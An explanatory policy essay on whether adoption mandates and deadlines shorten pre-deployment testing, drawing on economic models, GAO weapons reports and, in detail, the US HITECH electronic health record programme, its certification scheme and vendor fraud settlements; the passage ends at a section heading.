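# Do deadlines for adopting technology weaken the testing done beforehand?

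## What an adoption mandate is and how a fixed date can squeeze testing

An adoption mandate is a law, order, payment or penalty that a government uses to bring a technology into use, usually by a set date or up to a set share of users. An example is a law that fines hospitals without electronic records. Governments have used mandates to bring electronic records to clinics, automatic braking to railways and, more recently, AI systems to schools and ministries. They usually do so because adoption looks too slow without them, either because every hospital waits for the others to go first or because one party pays while another gets the benefit. Critics worry that a fixed date shortens the testing that should come before adoption. Defenders reply that a technology has no benefit until people use it, and that some mandates introduced testing where there had been none.

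Six other terms recur in this argument.

- *Deadline*: the fixed date by which adoption, or a regulator's decision, must happen. Example: every pharmacy must accept electronic prescriptions from 1 January.
- *Adoption quota*: a required number or share of users, sites or systems, with or without a date. Example: 70 per cent of a city's schools must use a digital textbook.
- *Pre-deployment evaluation*: any test of whether a technology works and is safe, before people depend on it. Example: nurses try an alarm system on simulated patients.
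- *Certification*: a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets set criteria. Example: an independent laboratory tests a kettle and a certifier issues the safety mark.
- *Self-certification*: a vendor's or user's own declaration that a product meets the criteria, with no independent test first. Example: a software firm ticks off a government checklist and starts selling.
- *Test gate*: a rule that deployment may not go ahead until the product has passed a stated test, whatever the date. Example: an airliner carries no passengers until the aviation authority has approved it.

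A certificate's value depends on the criteria behind it. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, from which a buyer would learn little about electrical safety. They think a supplier's own declaration suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets where the authorities can punish offenders and pull bad products from sale. Certification can give more confidence because the certifier has to be free of commercial pressure.

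Gates also vary in strength. *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a rule for the F-22 fighter. Before production began, the Secretary of Defense had to certify 433 hours of flight testing, about a tenth of the planned total, or explain to Congress why the testing fell short. The rule did not require any particular test results.

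### Where the pressure comes from

An adopter under a legal duty can lawfully choose only when to adopt and which product to use. A subsidy that expires leaves adoption optional, but late adopters lose the money, so they have reason to bunch up just before the expiry date. A penalty has a similar effect, except that an adopter with doubts about a product can pay the fine and wait, if the fine is small enough. A political target may have no legal force, but it puts pressure on the officials who promised to meet it, and they can pass that pressure down through budgets and inspections.

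Firms also rush when no government is involved. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which companies adopt a risky new technology faster than is good for society, because each company bears only part of any damage. So if a product is rushed under a mandate, the mandate is not necessarily the cause. Competing firms can also lose money by rushing. A flaw in the original Pentium chip cost Intel about $500 million in replacements, according to GAO, and Intel then overhauled its testing. Its later, far more complex chips took no longer to develop.

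### A schedule that slips

Suppose a country has 24 months to put a new system into every clinic. The plan allows 12 months to build it, 6 to test it and 6 to prepare the clinics by installing equipment, training staff and moving data across. Building overruns by 4 months. Because the deadline is set by law and the clinics still need 6 months to prepare, testing is cut from 6 months to 2.

| Stage | Plan | Outcome |
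|---|---|---|
| Building | 12 months (months 1–12) | 16 months (months 1–16) |
| Testing | 6 months (months 13–18) | 2 months (months 17–18) |
| Preparing clinics | 6 months (months 19–24) | 6 months (months 19–24) |

Building ran over by a third, so testing lost two thirds of its time. If it takes two months to find faults, fix them and test the fixes, there is now time for one round instead of the three planned.

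Testing is squeezed here only because it comes after building and because the date, the list of features and the preparation time are all fixed. To avoid this, the government could move the date to month 28 or drop features, or the testers could have started on finished parts in month 6.

In practice those exits are hard to use. Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a classic on managing software projects, that managers misjudge testing more than any other part of the schedule, because they expect few faults and learn otherwise only near the delivery date. His own rule was to give testing half the schedule, which would be 9 of the 18 months of building and testing above. The plan allowed 6, and the slip left 2. Hiring rarely saves the date, because the people who are already behind must train the newcomers, and every extra person adds more pairs who must coordinate. The manager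 can reschedule, trim the task openly, or watch it get "silently trimmed by hasty design and incomplete testing". Brooks was generalising from his own experience, but silent trimming is the outcome to look for under a mandate, since it leaves the official plan unchanged.

GAO found a similar problem in the US Army's THAAD anti-missile programme. Under pressure to field the weapon early, managers cut back ground tests, shipped components without thorough checks and overruled the testers who objected. Eight flight tests in a row then failed. Investigators traced the fourth failure to faulty software logic that fairly standard pre-flight tests could have caught. Development took 8 years instead of the planned 4, so the shortcuts did not save time. Officials working on the new US presidential aircraft also call the compressed time for testing their biggest risk, according to Breaking Defense's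 *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required health insurance marketplaces to be running by 1 January 2014, and sign-ups on HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, opened on 1 October 2013. The site broke down at launch. The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG (2017), found that policy work ran late and left less time for the technical build, that managers did not act on warnings, and that the agency responsible never seriously considered a delay. However, the inspector general put the lack of clear leadership first among the causes, ahead of the schedule. For the next enrolment season, the agency cut its list of features, tested extensively and held back functions that were not ready.

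### Targets, captive buyers and quality

A deadline could harm testing even with months to spare, because anyone can see whether a system went live on time and few can see how well somebody tested it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what follows when one job has a measurable part and an unmeasurable part. A principal (say, a ministry) pays an agent (a vendor) a bonus for the measurable part. Where the agent is indifferent to risk, the best rate for that bonus is

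α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the principal of an extra unit of measured work, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose extra punctuality is worth 10, extra care is worth 8 and the fraction is one half. The best bonus rate for punctuality is then 6. If care is worth 20 instead, the best rate is zero.

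Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate their theory with a builder remodeling a house, whose owner can observe the finishing date but cannot measure attention to detail. They assume that the builder will do a fair amount of work for a fixed fee, that he will divide his effort between speed and care as the owner asks, and that work done with no care is worth nothing. Any bonus for finishing on time would then lead him to put all his effort into speed, so the best contract has no such bonus. Those assumptions are extreme, and a ministry's situation differs from a homeowner's. But the theory also explains why commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion, since commercial buyers can specify and check quality. On this account, a deadline is dangerous when nobody can verify quality but fairly harmless otherwise.

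Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest two remedies. A principal can restrict what the agent does instead of paying for results, which is roughly how a test gate works, or can assign the hard-to-measure work to separate people. GAO's evidence suggests that the second remedy may not be enough. The Pentagon already had separate test organisations, but managers overruled testers on THAAD and two other programmes. According to GAO, testers at Intel and Boeing had influence because product managers believed that testers helped sell the product.

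That belief depends on customers being free to refuse, and a mandate may take that freedom away. If every hospital must buy some system by June, vendors as a group can count on the sales, and a vendor that can install by June has an edge over one with a better product. A hospital that dislikes everything on offer still has to pick something, so it can't check quality by refusing to buy. GAO drew the same contrast between commercial firms, whose customers could go elsewhere, and weapons programmes, where late and costly delivery did not necessarily threaten success. The Army bought 6,700 cargo trailers before tests showed that they damaged the trucks pulling them, and most ended up in storage. The parallel is loose, because the Pentagon is a single buyer that chose not to refuse, while vendors under a civilian mandate still compete with one another for orders.

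### The case for setting a date

A government that pays for a technology, or orders people to use it, has to set criteria for what counts as the technology, and someone has to check that products meet them. A mandate can therefore create a certification scheme in a market where vendors previously tested as much or as little as they liked. Legal requirements already support such schemes for ordinary goods. Carnahan and Phelps describe US rules that require independent testing of children's products, and rules for radio transmitters under which certifiers also sample products already on sale. Neither rule requires anyone to buy anything, but both show that the state can create demand for tests as well as for products.

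Waiting to adopt a technology can do a lot of harm. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared two futures for self-driving cars. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and improve as they cover more miles. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early start saves 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios examined. Kalra and Groves also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stall the technology, and that no accepted method existed for showing that a car was safer than a human driver. The second warning matters most here, because their result supports a lower safety standard, but someone still has to test whether the first cars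 are 10 per cent safer than human drivers or 10 per cent worse.

Testing does not always take much time, either. GAO reported that Boeing tested its 777-200 airliner harder and earlier than it had tested the plane's predecessor, and cut changes, errors and rework by more than 60 per cent. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that independent oversight of weapons testing had added only limited cost and time.

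The deepest argument for speed is that some faults appear only in wide use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, puts it into a model with two periods. A technology brings a benefit *b* in each period and may also do damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner thinks harm has probability μ, and if the harm is real, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of people who adopt. Full adoption therefore settles the question. If adoption is reversible, its expected value is

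b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight on the second period. Put in b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and a 35 per cent chance of harm. The first period loses 0.4 on average, but the second is worth 0.585, because the planner continues only if no harm has appeared. Adopting at once is the better choice, even for a planner who expects to lose at first.

If nobody can undo the adoption, the same numbers give a loss of 0.76. Gans accepts that irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious, but finds that a mildly pessimistic one may still want to learn from a small first step, in effect a pilot (a limited trial in real use). Gans also finds that if a laboratory can detect the harm, the chance to learn is no reason to hurry. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives with time, however many people adopt, and that some sectors cannot reverse adoption. They conclude that adoption should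 start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. They give putting chatbots into secondary schools as an example of a step that may be irreversible.

Which model fits depends on the technology. Laboratory testing can find a missing safety check in a drug-dosing program, but it can't show whether students will slowly stop doing their own writing. Gans's argument also requires someone to notice and report the harm. If the pressure that shortens testing also discourages fault reports, people will learn less from wide use than the model assumes.

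### What would count as evidence

Short testing before a deadline is easy to document, but on its own it is weak evidence that the deadline reduced testing. That requires a comparison with the testing that would have happened without the mandate, which nobody observes directly. In the invented programme, the testers lost 4 months against the plan, but without the mandate there might have been no plan. The vendor might have sold the same system to the same clinics over ten years after a month of in-house checks, in which case the mandate doubled the testing. Or each clinic might have spent a year trying the system before buying it. The planned schedule is a poor substitute for that comparison, since officials may have drawn it up to fit the date.

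Better evidence comes from comparing similar products or places, some under a deadline and some not, or decisions made on either side of a cut-off, as researchers have done for drug reviews. Even then, the amount of testing and the amount of harm have to be measured separately, because two months of good tests may find more problems than six months of poor ones. According to GAO, the Navy's SLAM-ER missile went through more than 6,000 tests, some under unrealistically easy conditions, but only 5 of 11 firings succeeded once it reached its customers.

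The known cases also over-represent failures. HHS OIG interviewed 86 people and read thousands of documents about HealthCare.gov after its launch failed publicly. Few auditors look that closely at a system that went live on time and worked. If 20 of 100 programmes with deadlines fail, and auditors study 15 of the failures and 4 of the successes, 79 per cent of the audited cases will be failures, though the true rate is 20 per cent. GAO's evidence is skewed further in the same direction because GAO compared troubled weapons programmes with commercial firms chosen for their reputation for quality.

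## US electronic health records: incentive deadlines, certification and vendors

In February 2009, as part of an economic stimulus law, the US Congress passed the HITECH Act (Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health) to move doctors and hospitals from paper charts to electronic records. Congress offered them money for a limited number of years to adopt certified software, followed by payment cuts for those that did not. Vendors therefore faced a deadline and a new certification scheme at the same time. Congress also left out some kinds of hospital, which can serve as a comparison group.

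The money came through Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes. A doctor could collect up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare or $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, according to the Justice Department's 2017 *United States' Complaint in Intervention* against the software vendor eClinicalWorks. Acute care hospitals collected $21 billion, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. That would average about $5 million each across the 4,268 eligible hospitals in one study. From 2015, Medicare also paid less to doctors and hospitals that did not use certified records.

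To collect the incentive payments, a provider had to show "meaningful use" of a certified record, and the programme became known as Meaningful Use. In Stage 1 a doctor generally had to meet fifteen core objectives and five more from a list of ten. In Stage 2 the requirement was seventeen core objectives and three more from a list of six. Doctors declared each year that they had met the objectives, and auditors checked some of the claims.

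The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of the payments, set deadlines based on when a provider had joined the program. Under the timetable in CMS's *Modifications to the Medicare and Medicaid Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program* (2014), providers who joined in 2011 or 2012 had to start Stage 2 in 2014 and Stage 3 in 2016. In 2014 all providers, including newcomers, needed software certified to the 2014 Edition of the criteria.

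| Stage | Software criteria | Final rules | Planned start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 Edition | July 2010 | 2011 | Started in 2011 |
| 2 | 2014 Edition | September 2012 | 2014 | CMS accepted older software in 2014 and required the new edition in 2015 |
| 3 | 2015 Edition | October 2015 | 2016 | CMS moved the date to 2017, then to 2018 |

### How much adoption the money bought

When the act passed, only about 9 per cent of American hospitals had even a basic electronic record, on a narrow definition of "basic". Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard, writing in *Health Affairs* (2017), compared 4,268 hospitals that could claim the payments with 851 that could not, from 2008 to 2015. Among eligible hospitals, the share with an electronic record rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year afterwards,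 according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

Since the ineligible hospitals sped up too, the fair measure of the money's effect is the extra acceleration among the eligible ones:

(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 percentage points a year

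Over the five years from 2011 to 2015 that comes to about 39 points. The calculation assumes that without the money both groups would have sped up by the same amount. This is open to doubt, because the ineligible hospitals were mostly of other kinds, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, and had hardly begun to adopt. If acute care hospitals were about to speed up anyway, the estimate includes some adoption that the money did not cause. Still, the jump was large and it came when the payments did. At the old pace, hospitals would have needed nearly thirty years to go from 9 per cent to full adoption. Small and rural hospitals lagged even with the money on offer, according to AJMC's *EHR Adoption in US Hospitals Progresses but Challenges Persist*.

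The mandate achieved the adoption Congress wanted. It also led thousands of hospitals, and far more doctors, to shop for the same kind of product in the same few years.

### What the certificate covered

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a unit of the US health department, ran the certification scheme. Congress had called it voluntary. In practice a vendor without a certificate was asking its customers to give up the payments. Certification worked like this:

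1. The health department published the criteria in editions, each tied to a stage of the programme.
2. The vendor chose which criteria to claim, or claimed the full set as a "complete EHR". It attested to a certification body authorised by ONC that the product met them, and it had to name any extra software that the product relied on.
3. An accredited laboratory ran the product through test scripts. These listed every step that the vendor would have to perform, and vendors could read them beforehand.
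4. The certification body issued the certificate, relying on the laboratory's results and on what the vendor had said about the product.
5. For a later version, the vendor could attest that no change had harmed the certified functions. The new version then inherited the certificate without a test.
6. Certification bodies could retest products already on sale.

Steps 2 and 5 are self-certification within a certification scheme. The laboratory saw the product perform only the steps in the script. The scheme relied on the vendor's word for everything else, including whether the function worked for other drugs and patients and would work in a doctor's office. The Justice Department described the testing as a snapshot that did not confirm that a product met a criterion in every scenario.

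When the test scripts are published, vendors know what they have to build, and two laboratories will judge the same product in the same way. This is sensible if vendors are honest and only need to know the standard, but it offers little protection against a vendor that builds its product just to pass the scripted tests.

### Who tested whether clinicians could use it

A laboratory could confirm that a product could record an allergy, but not that a busy nurse would enter it in the right place. The 2014 Edition added a requirement on this, called "safety-enhanced design". Vendors had to state their user-centred design process (a formal way of building users' needs into a product throughout its development), test eight functions with users and report the results, but there was no pass mark. The eight functions included electronic prescribing, decision support, and medication and allergy lists,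 according to *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*.

Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, and colleagues checked those reports for a study in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2015. They took the 50 vendors whose customers had claimed most often between April 2013 and November 2014, according to Parks, in *Framework evaluates top 20 EHRs*, an article for the American Medical Association. Their main results appear in Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards*:

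- About a third of the vendors analysed stated no user-centred design process, although the rules required one.
- 63 per cent tested with fewer than the recommended 15 users.
- 17 per cent used no physicians to test systems meant for physicians.
- A further 12 per cent gave too little detail to tell whether any physicians had taken part.

All of these products were certified. The missing design statements are the most damning result, because the statements were compulsory and a certifier could have noticed their absence by reading the form. Testing with 15 users was only recommended, but larger tests are more likely to reveal faults. If a fault would affect one user in ten, a test with 15 users has a 79 per cent chance of showing it at least once, compared with 41 per cent for a test with 5 users.

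Deadlines seem to explain only part of these problems. Ratwani and a colleague, Terry Fairbanks, described their team's visits to nine vendors, made under contract to ONC, at ONC's *Implementation and Usability Hearing* (2013). Some vendors had no user-centred process and thought that answering customers' requests amounted to one. Others understood the idea but could not fully carry it out, and some had rigorous processes and efficient tests. Vendors commonly complained about the rapid timelines and about the formal test at the end of development, which came too late for them to correct that version. Ratwani and Fairbanks thought that the money spent on the final test would do more good earlier in the design. How well a vendor did was unrelated to its size, which weakens the idea that small firms simply had too few staff. Time pressure is also a weak explanation for an undocumented design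 process, since writing down an existing one takes very little time.

A follow-up by MedStar and the American Medical Association scored 20 common products on a 15-point scale, using the vendors' own test reports. Only three met every basic capability, according to Parks. Three products, two from Allscripts and one from McKesson, got full marks. Miliard's *See the highest-rated EHRs for usability* lists the lowest scorers as NextGen (9.5), Epic (9), Dr Systems and Greenway (7 each) and eClinicalWorks (5). The scale measures how well a vendor designed and tested its product, not how the product felt to use, so a low score is evidence of thin testing and only indirectly of bad software. Even so, three of the bottom five vendors later paid to settle claims that they had deceived their certifiers.

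### The 2014 Edition meets the calendar

The health department published the 2014 Edition on 4 September 2012. Hospitals' reporting year for 2014 began on 1 October 2013, and doctors' on 1 January 2014. CMS had shortened the reporting period for 2014 to three months, so a hospital could start as late as 1 July 2014. The final rules came out 22 months before that last possible start. In that time, vendors had to write the software and get it certified, and every existing customer had to install it and train staff.

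Vendors soon fell behind. *The Meaningful Use Train Is Simply Moving Too Fast* (Steele, 2013) reports that by September 2013 laboratories and certifiers had cleared only 15 complete products for doctors' offices, from 12 vendors, compared with 472 in Stage 1. Steele ran a records vendor and had an interest in delay, but the big associations of doctors and hospitals were also asking for one. He expected most major vendors to get certificates by the end of the year, but he worried that the products would be "certified, but unusable".

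In spring 2014, CMS published a proposal for relief, *Modifications to the Medicare and Medicaid Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs* (2014), in which it accepted that certificates had come later than expected and that hospitals had lost time for safety work, training and changes to routines. More than 350,000 providers had already received money for using the 2011 Edition, and all of them needed to upgrade. Provider associations reported an installation backlog of many months. CMS also acknowledged that some functions needed patches once they were in live use.

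InformationWeek's *Meaningful Use Deadlines Clash With Software Best Practices* describes St. Claire, a midsized Kentucky hospital that received five major patches after installing the certified release from its vendor, Meditech. The hospital's staff had to run a cycle of testing for each patch. Many of the patches were needed because regulators told Meditech after certification that it had misread what they wanted, so certification had not ensured that the product did what the rules intended.

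In September 2014, CMS published a final rule that let providers use 2011 Edition software, or a mix of the 2011 and 2014 Editions, for 2014 only if delays in the 2014 Edition's availability had kept them from fully installing it. The 2014 Edition became compulsory in 2015, and providers who had joined the incentive program in 2011 or 2012 had until 2017 to begin Stage 3, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2014). CMS later extended the Stage 3 deadline to 2018.

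On paper, CMS kept the testing requirements when it relaxed the deadline. It did not drop a criterion or let anyone sell uncertified software as certified. But the relief rule took effect on 1 October 2014, the day after the hospitals' reporting year ended. It could excuse hospitals that had missed the date, as the proposal in May had given some warning it would, but it could not give time back to those that had already rushed. Vendors had rushed a year or more earlier, when the original date still stood. A government that moves a deadline at the last minute is therefore blamed for the delay but gains very little extra testing.

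### Sixteen drug codes

Most of the evidence about vendors comes from lawsuits. In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors of electronic health records for doctors' offices, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle the US government's claims. The account that follows is the government's. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims* states that the claims "are allegations only", and no court found the company liable.

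Under the 2014 Edition, a record system had to send electronic prescriptions using RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a code for every drug, formulation and dose, so that the pharmacy's computer would interpret the order as the doctor meant it. In April 2013 eClinicalWorks attested to its certification body that its software met all the criteria, although it had not built RxNorm into its prescribing functions. According to the Justice Department, the company's staff found the sixteen drugs to be tested in the published test scripts and typed their codes directly into the software. The laboratory followed its script and saw sixteen correct codes, and the certification body certified the software as a complete EHR on 24 July 2013.

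If the full vocabulary held 20,000 codes, software that contained only sixteen of them would have a 0.08 per cent chance of getting a randomly chosen drug right. Adding one unannounced drug to the end of the script would have shown almost every time that the other codes were missing, and it would have taken a minute or two. More testing of the same kind would have found nothing. In May 2015, long after the rush for certificates, the certification body retested this function with the same sixteen drugs, and the product passed again. It did not send RxNorm codes for most customers until August 2016.

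The deadline can't explain that second pass, because the test would have been just as predictable if the deadline had been a decade away. The payments made the certificate worth faking. By November 2016, 39,480 providers using the software had told the government that they qualified for them. Each could receive up to $43,720 from Medicare alone, while the settlement comes to about $3,900 per provider.

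The government also said that eClinicalWorks released software without adequate testing and relied on customers to find the bugs. Some bugs the company had labelled critical or urgent stayed on its list for months or years, and fixes made for one customer could vanish in a later version. The certification body caught one failure in the spring of 2015, when it concluded that users could not export their patients' records in bulk as the criteria required. But the case began with Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City and, unlike any laboratory, had seen the product in use. He sued on the government's behalf and received about $30 million of the settlement.

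The settlement required eClinicalWorks to hire an outside organisation to assess its software quality controls and report twice a year, which is closer to real testing than anything in the certification scheme. The company said that the investigation had centred on technical certification requirements, according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. This has some merit, since some customers' prescriptions were sent with working codes from another system. But the government also said that a business partner had warned the company in 2014 and 2015 that some prescriptions had drug descriptions that did not match their codes.

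### The race to certify first

The eClinicalWorks case does not show that the company cheated because it was short of time. A later case, against the vendor NextGen, comes much closer to showing that a vendor did so. Two nurses who used NextGen's software in South Carolina's prisons brought the suit, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $31 million. NextGen denies wrongdoing, according to Medical Economics' *EHR programmer NextGen Healthcare fined $31M for false claims, paid references* (2023).

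The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023) against NextGen quotes the company's internal messages. Throughout 2012 and early 2013, managers set demanding deadlines and told staff that they could not lag behind competitors in getting certified. To save time, NextGen moved some required functions out of its main product and into separate templates, which were quicker to change. When these were not ready either, it built a temporary version only for the certification test. Waiting for the real one would have meant a delay of more than two months, which managers noted would hurt sales. An employee called the approach "smoke & mirrors", and a manager later wrote that the product "was always hacked to pass".

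NextGen took the test in February 2013 and received its certificate in March, six months after the rules came out. It finished and released the product that autumn, seven or eight months after passing the test with functions that it never sold. Customers who installed the released version found that it could not record family histories in the required code, and that even with the extra templates it miscalculated some patients' body mass index. Three later versions were certified without a test because NextGen attested that nothing relevant had changed. One of them, 5.8.2, scored 9.5 in the usability ranking.

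The mandate set up this race between vendors, though firms also race their competitors without government involvement. Every customer needed a 2014 Edition product within the same window, so an early certificate was very valuable, and a vendor that cut corners could get one months before a vendor that did the work. NextGen and eClinicalWorks both held complete certificates by September 2013, so they should be among the 12 vendors that Steele counted. Both later settled claims that they had deceived the certifiers. The government alleged the same motive against Greenway, which agreed in 2019 to pay $57.25 million. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, Greenway had wanted to be among the first to certify and had built its software to pass the public scripts.

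An earlier version of Greenway's product miscounted how often doctors gave patients a summary of their visit, which doctors had to do for a certain share of patients to receive incentive payments. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million to Settle False Claims*, Greenway knew of the error and left it uncorrected so that its customers would continue to qualify. The error benefited both the vendor and the doctors, so nobody who noticed it had a reason to complain. Greenway settled without admitting liability, and the prosecutor could not identify any patient who had been harmed, according to Associated Press (2019).

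All three companies also paid customers to recommend their products, the government said. eClinicalWorks paid up to $500 for each new provider a customer brought in, and marked customers who would not praise the product as "not referenceable". McDermott Will & Emery notes that paid references are common in the software industry and that a court might not have called them kickbacks. But they matter for the theory that buyers will punish bad quality, because a small practice choosing a record system had only the certificate and other doctors' opinions to go on, and the same vendors were accused of corrupting both.

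### Was it any better before?

Defenders of the programme reply that before 2009 electronic records were clumsy and nobody had to test them. They are surely right that the records were clumsy. The government's case against eClinicalWorks supports this, since the company acknowledged in 2009, before the first certification criteria existed, that its audit logs (the record of who changed what in a patient's chart) reported some orders wrongly.

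The second half of the reply needs more care. A private commission had certified record systems since 2006 against a long list of required functions, so it may have tested each product as thoroughly as ONC's laboratories did. The reply works better as a claim that federal certification reached more vendors. A vendor could ignore the commission without its customers losing any payments, but from 2011 customers using an uncertified product could not collect the programme's money. The clearest gain was in usability testing. Before the 2014 Edition, no federal rule required vendors to test usability or report the results, and Ratwani and colleagues could not have made their criticisms without those public reports. The products with full marks show that a vendor could test usability properly while meeting the same deadlines as everyone else.

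Comparing 2014 and 2015 Edition products gives a rough check on how much the deadlines mattered, because vendors had more time for the 2015 Edition after CMS delayed Stage 3 to 2018. If haste had been the main problem with the 2014 products, the 2015 products should have been clearly better. *Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability* (Gomes and Ratwani, 2019) compared the two for 27 vendors, using a standard questionnaire that scores satisfaction from 0 to 100. The average rose from 73.2 to 75.0, a difference well within chance. Scores rose for 13 vendors and fell for 12. Vendors reported these scores themselves, and the sample was small, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. Still, it suggests that most vendors with poor usability had it for reasons other than the deadlines.

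Some doctors, however, thought the programme had made electronic health records harder to use. At the 2013 hearing, Joseph Heyman, a member of one of ONC's advisory groups, said each new criterion had made his own system less usable, and Ratwani and Fairbanks agreed that vendors often integrated new criteria badly. Other speakers said usability had improved.

The reply is weakest on the testing that hospitals do themselves. Most hospital technology managers let others install a new release first and find the bugs, then try the software in a test environment before staff depend on it. No federal rule required any of this, and statistics seldom cover it. St. Claire's technology chief had to give up this practice for the 2014 Edition. For another Meditech product, due in 2015 and tied to no deadline, he planned to wait until at least 2017.

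## US electronic health records: harm reports and patient outcomes

St. Claire usually waited for others to find the bugs in a new release. A hospital that does this depends on the others to share what they find, but many hospitals had signed contracts that forbade sharing such information, and no law required vendors to share it instead.

### Why so few failures came to light

In March 2009, a month after Congress passed HITECH, the sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda argued in *JAMA* that vendors of electronic health records were virtually "liability-free", according to Penn Medicine, Koppel's institution. Hold-harmless clauses in the vendors' contracts made customers responsible for software errors, on the theory that doctors and nurses are "learned intermediaries" who should catch a program's mistakes before they reach a patient. Nondisclosure clauses stopped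 hospitals from describing faults openly, even to other hospitals that used the same product.

The learned-intermediary theory works only for faults that clinicians can notice. Koppel and Kreda mention software that confused kilograms with pounds when calculating a dose, and software that wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. A nurse may spot an absurd dose but would not notice a missing warning. The American Medical Informatics Association later called hold-harmless clauses unethical, according to CAP Today's *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (2011).

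Nondisclosure clauses were common in vendors' contracts. In 2015 Politico used public records requests to obtain eleven contracts with six of the biggest vendors, and ten contained such a clause. It is less clear whether the clauses silenced anyone. *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), a study that ONC commissioned from the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, found little evidence about their effect. The committee behind it still thought the clauses made users less willing to share things like screenshots of a confusing display. It also noted that many customers did not know what they had signed, and people can't be deterred by a clause they don't know about. Fear of lawsuits and having nowhere to send a report may have mattered more.

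Vendors had borrowed these clauses from ordinary business software contracts, so the mandate did not create them. But a buyer facing a deadline to qualify for payments is in a weak position to negotiate standard contract terms.

The second gap was in incident reporting, the collection of failures and harms found after deployment. Makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. The FDA regarded electronic records as devices but chose not to enforce its device rules on them. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, vendors told the agency in May 2008 to exclude their products from review, partly to speed up adoption. An executive of Epic, one of the largest vendors, argued in 2010 that regulation might limit innovation when it was needed most. Its rival Cerner already reported problems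 voluntarily and supported making these reports compulsory.

This is the most direct link in the record between the push for adoption and weak reporting, because vendors cited the push for adoption as an argument against stronger reporting. But this was only the vendors' argument, and the FDA had other reasons not to regulate. The Institute of Medicine's committee doubted that the agency had enough staff, or that rules written for off-the-shelf devices suited software that every hospital customises.

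Reports that people did write went to several systems. Twenty-six states required hospitals to report serious events, the FDA ran its own system, and "patient safety organisations" collected confidential reports from clinicians. Each system recorded different data, so nobody could combine the reports into one total. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because of a cluttered screen will also tend to report a medication error, and may not mention the screen. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a non-profit research group, researchers examined 9,000 medication events related to health IT at three children's facilities and concluded that poor usability had contributed to 3,243 of them. In one case, a transplant patient missed several days of a drug that prevents organ rejection.

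### The FDA's count

In February 2010 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, told ONC's advisers that the agency had received 260 reports of health software malfunctions in two years, including 44 injuries and 6 deaths. Systems had mixed up patients, lost data and filed test results under the wrong name. One operating-room system kept freezing during surgery, and staff re-entered the lost data partly from a nurse's memory. In December, Shuren (2010) told the Institute of Medicine's committee that the total since January 2008 had reached about 370, which was probably a small percentage of actual events. The causes he listed included failure to test the software before distribution, on installation or during maintenance.

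The count is best read as a lower bound, because reporting was voluntary and someone had to recognise that the software had contributed to an injury before reporting it. Evidence from elsewhere in medicine suggests the shortfall was large. In one study the committee cited, adverse events occurred in a third of hospital admissions, and the hospitals' own reporting systems caught 1 per cent of those events.

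In spring 2012 the ECRI Institute, a non-profit safety organisation, asked 36 hospitals to report every problem with health software that had harmed a patient or could have done. They sent in 171 reports in nine weeks, including eight injuries and three possible deaths, a rate of about 27 reports per hospital per year. The FDA's 370 reports over three years, spread across some 5,000 American hospitals, come to one a year for every 40 hospitals. The ECRI hospitals were volunteers, and more hospitals had electronic records by 2012, but those differences can't account for a roughly thousandfold gap in reporting.

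David Blumenthal, who led ONC and so was in charge of promoting adoption, called the FDA's evidence "anecdotal and fragmented", according to MedCity News' *EMR related death are anecdotal feds top doc says* (2010). He was right, because the FDA had not confirmed that software caused each event, and an unverified list can include false alarms while missing most real cases. The FDA's count also ends in December 2010, and the first incentive payments came in 2011, so the best-known harm figures for American health records don't cover the rollout that the payments produced.

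### A safety centre without money

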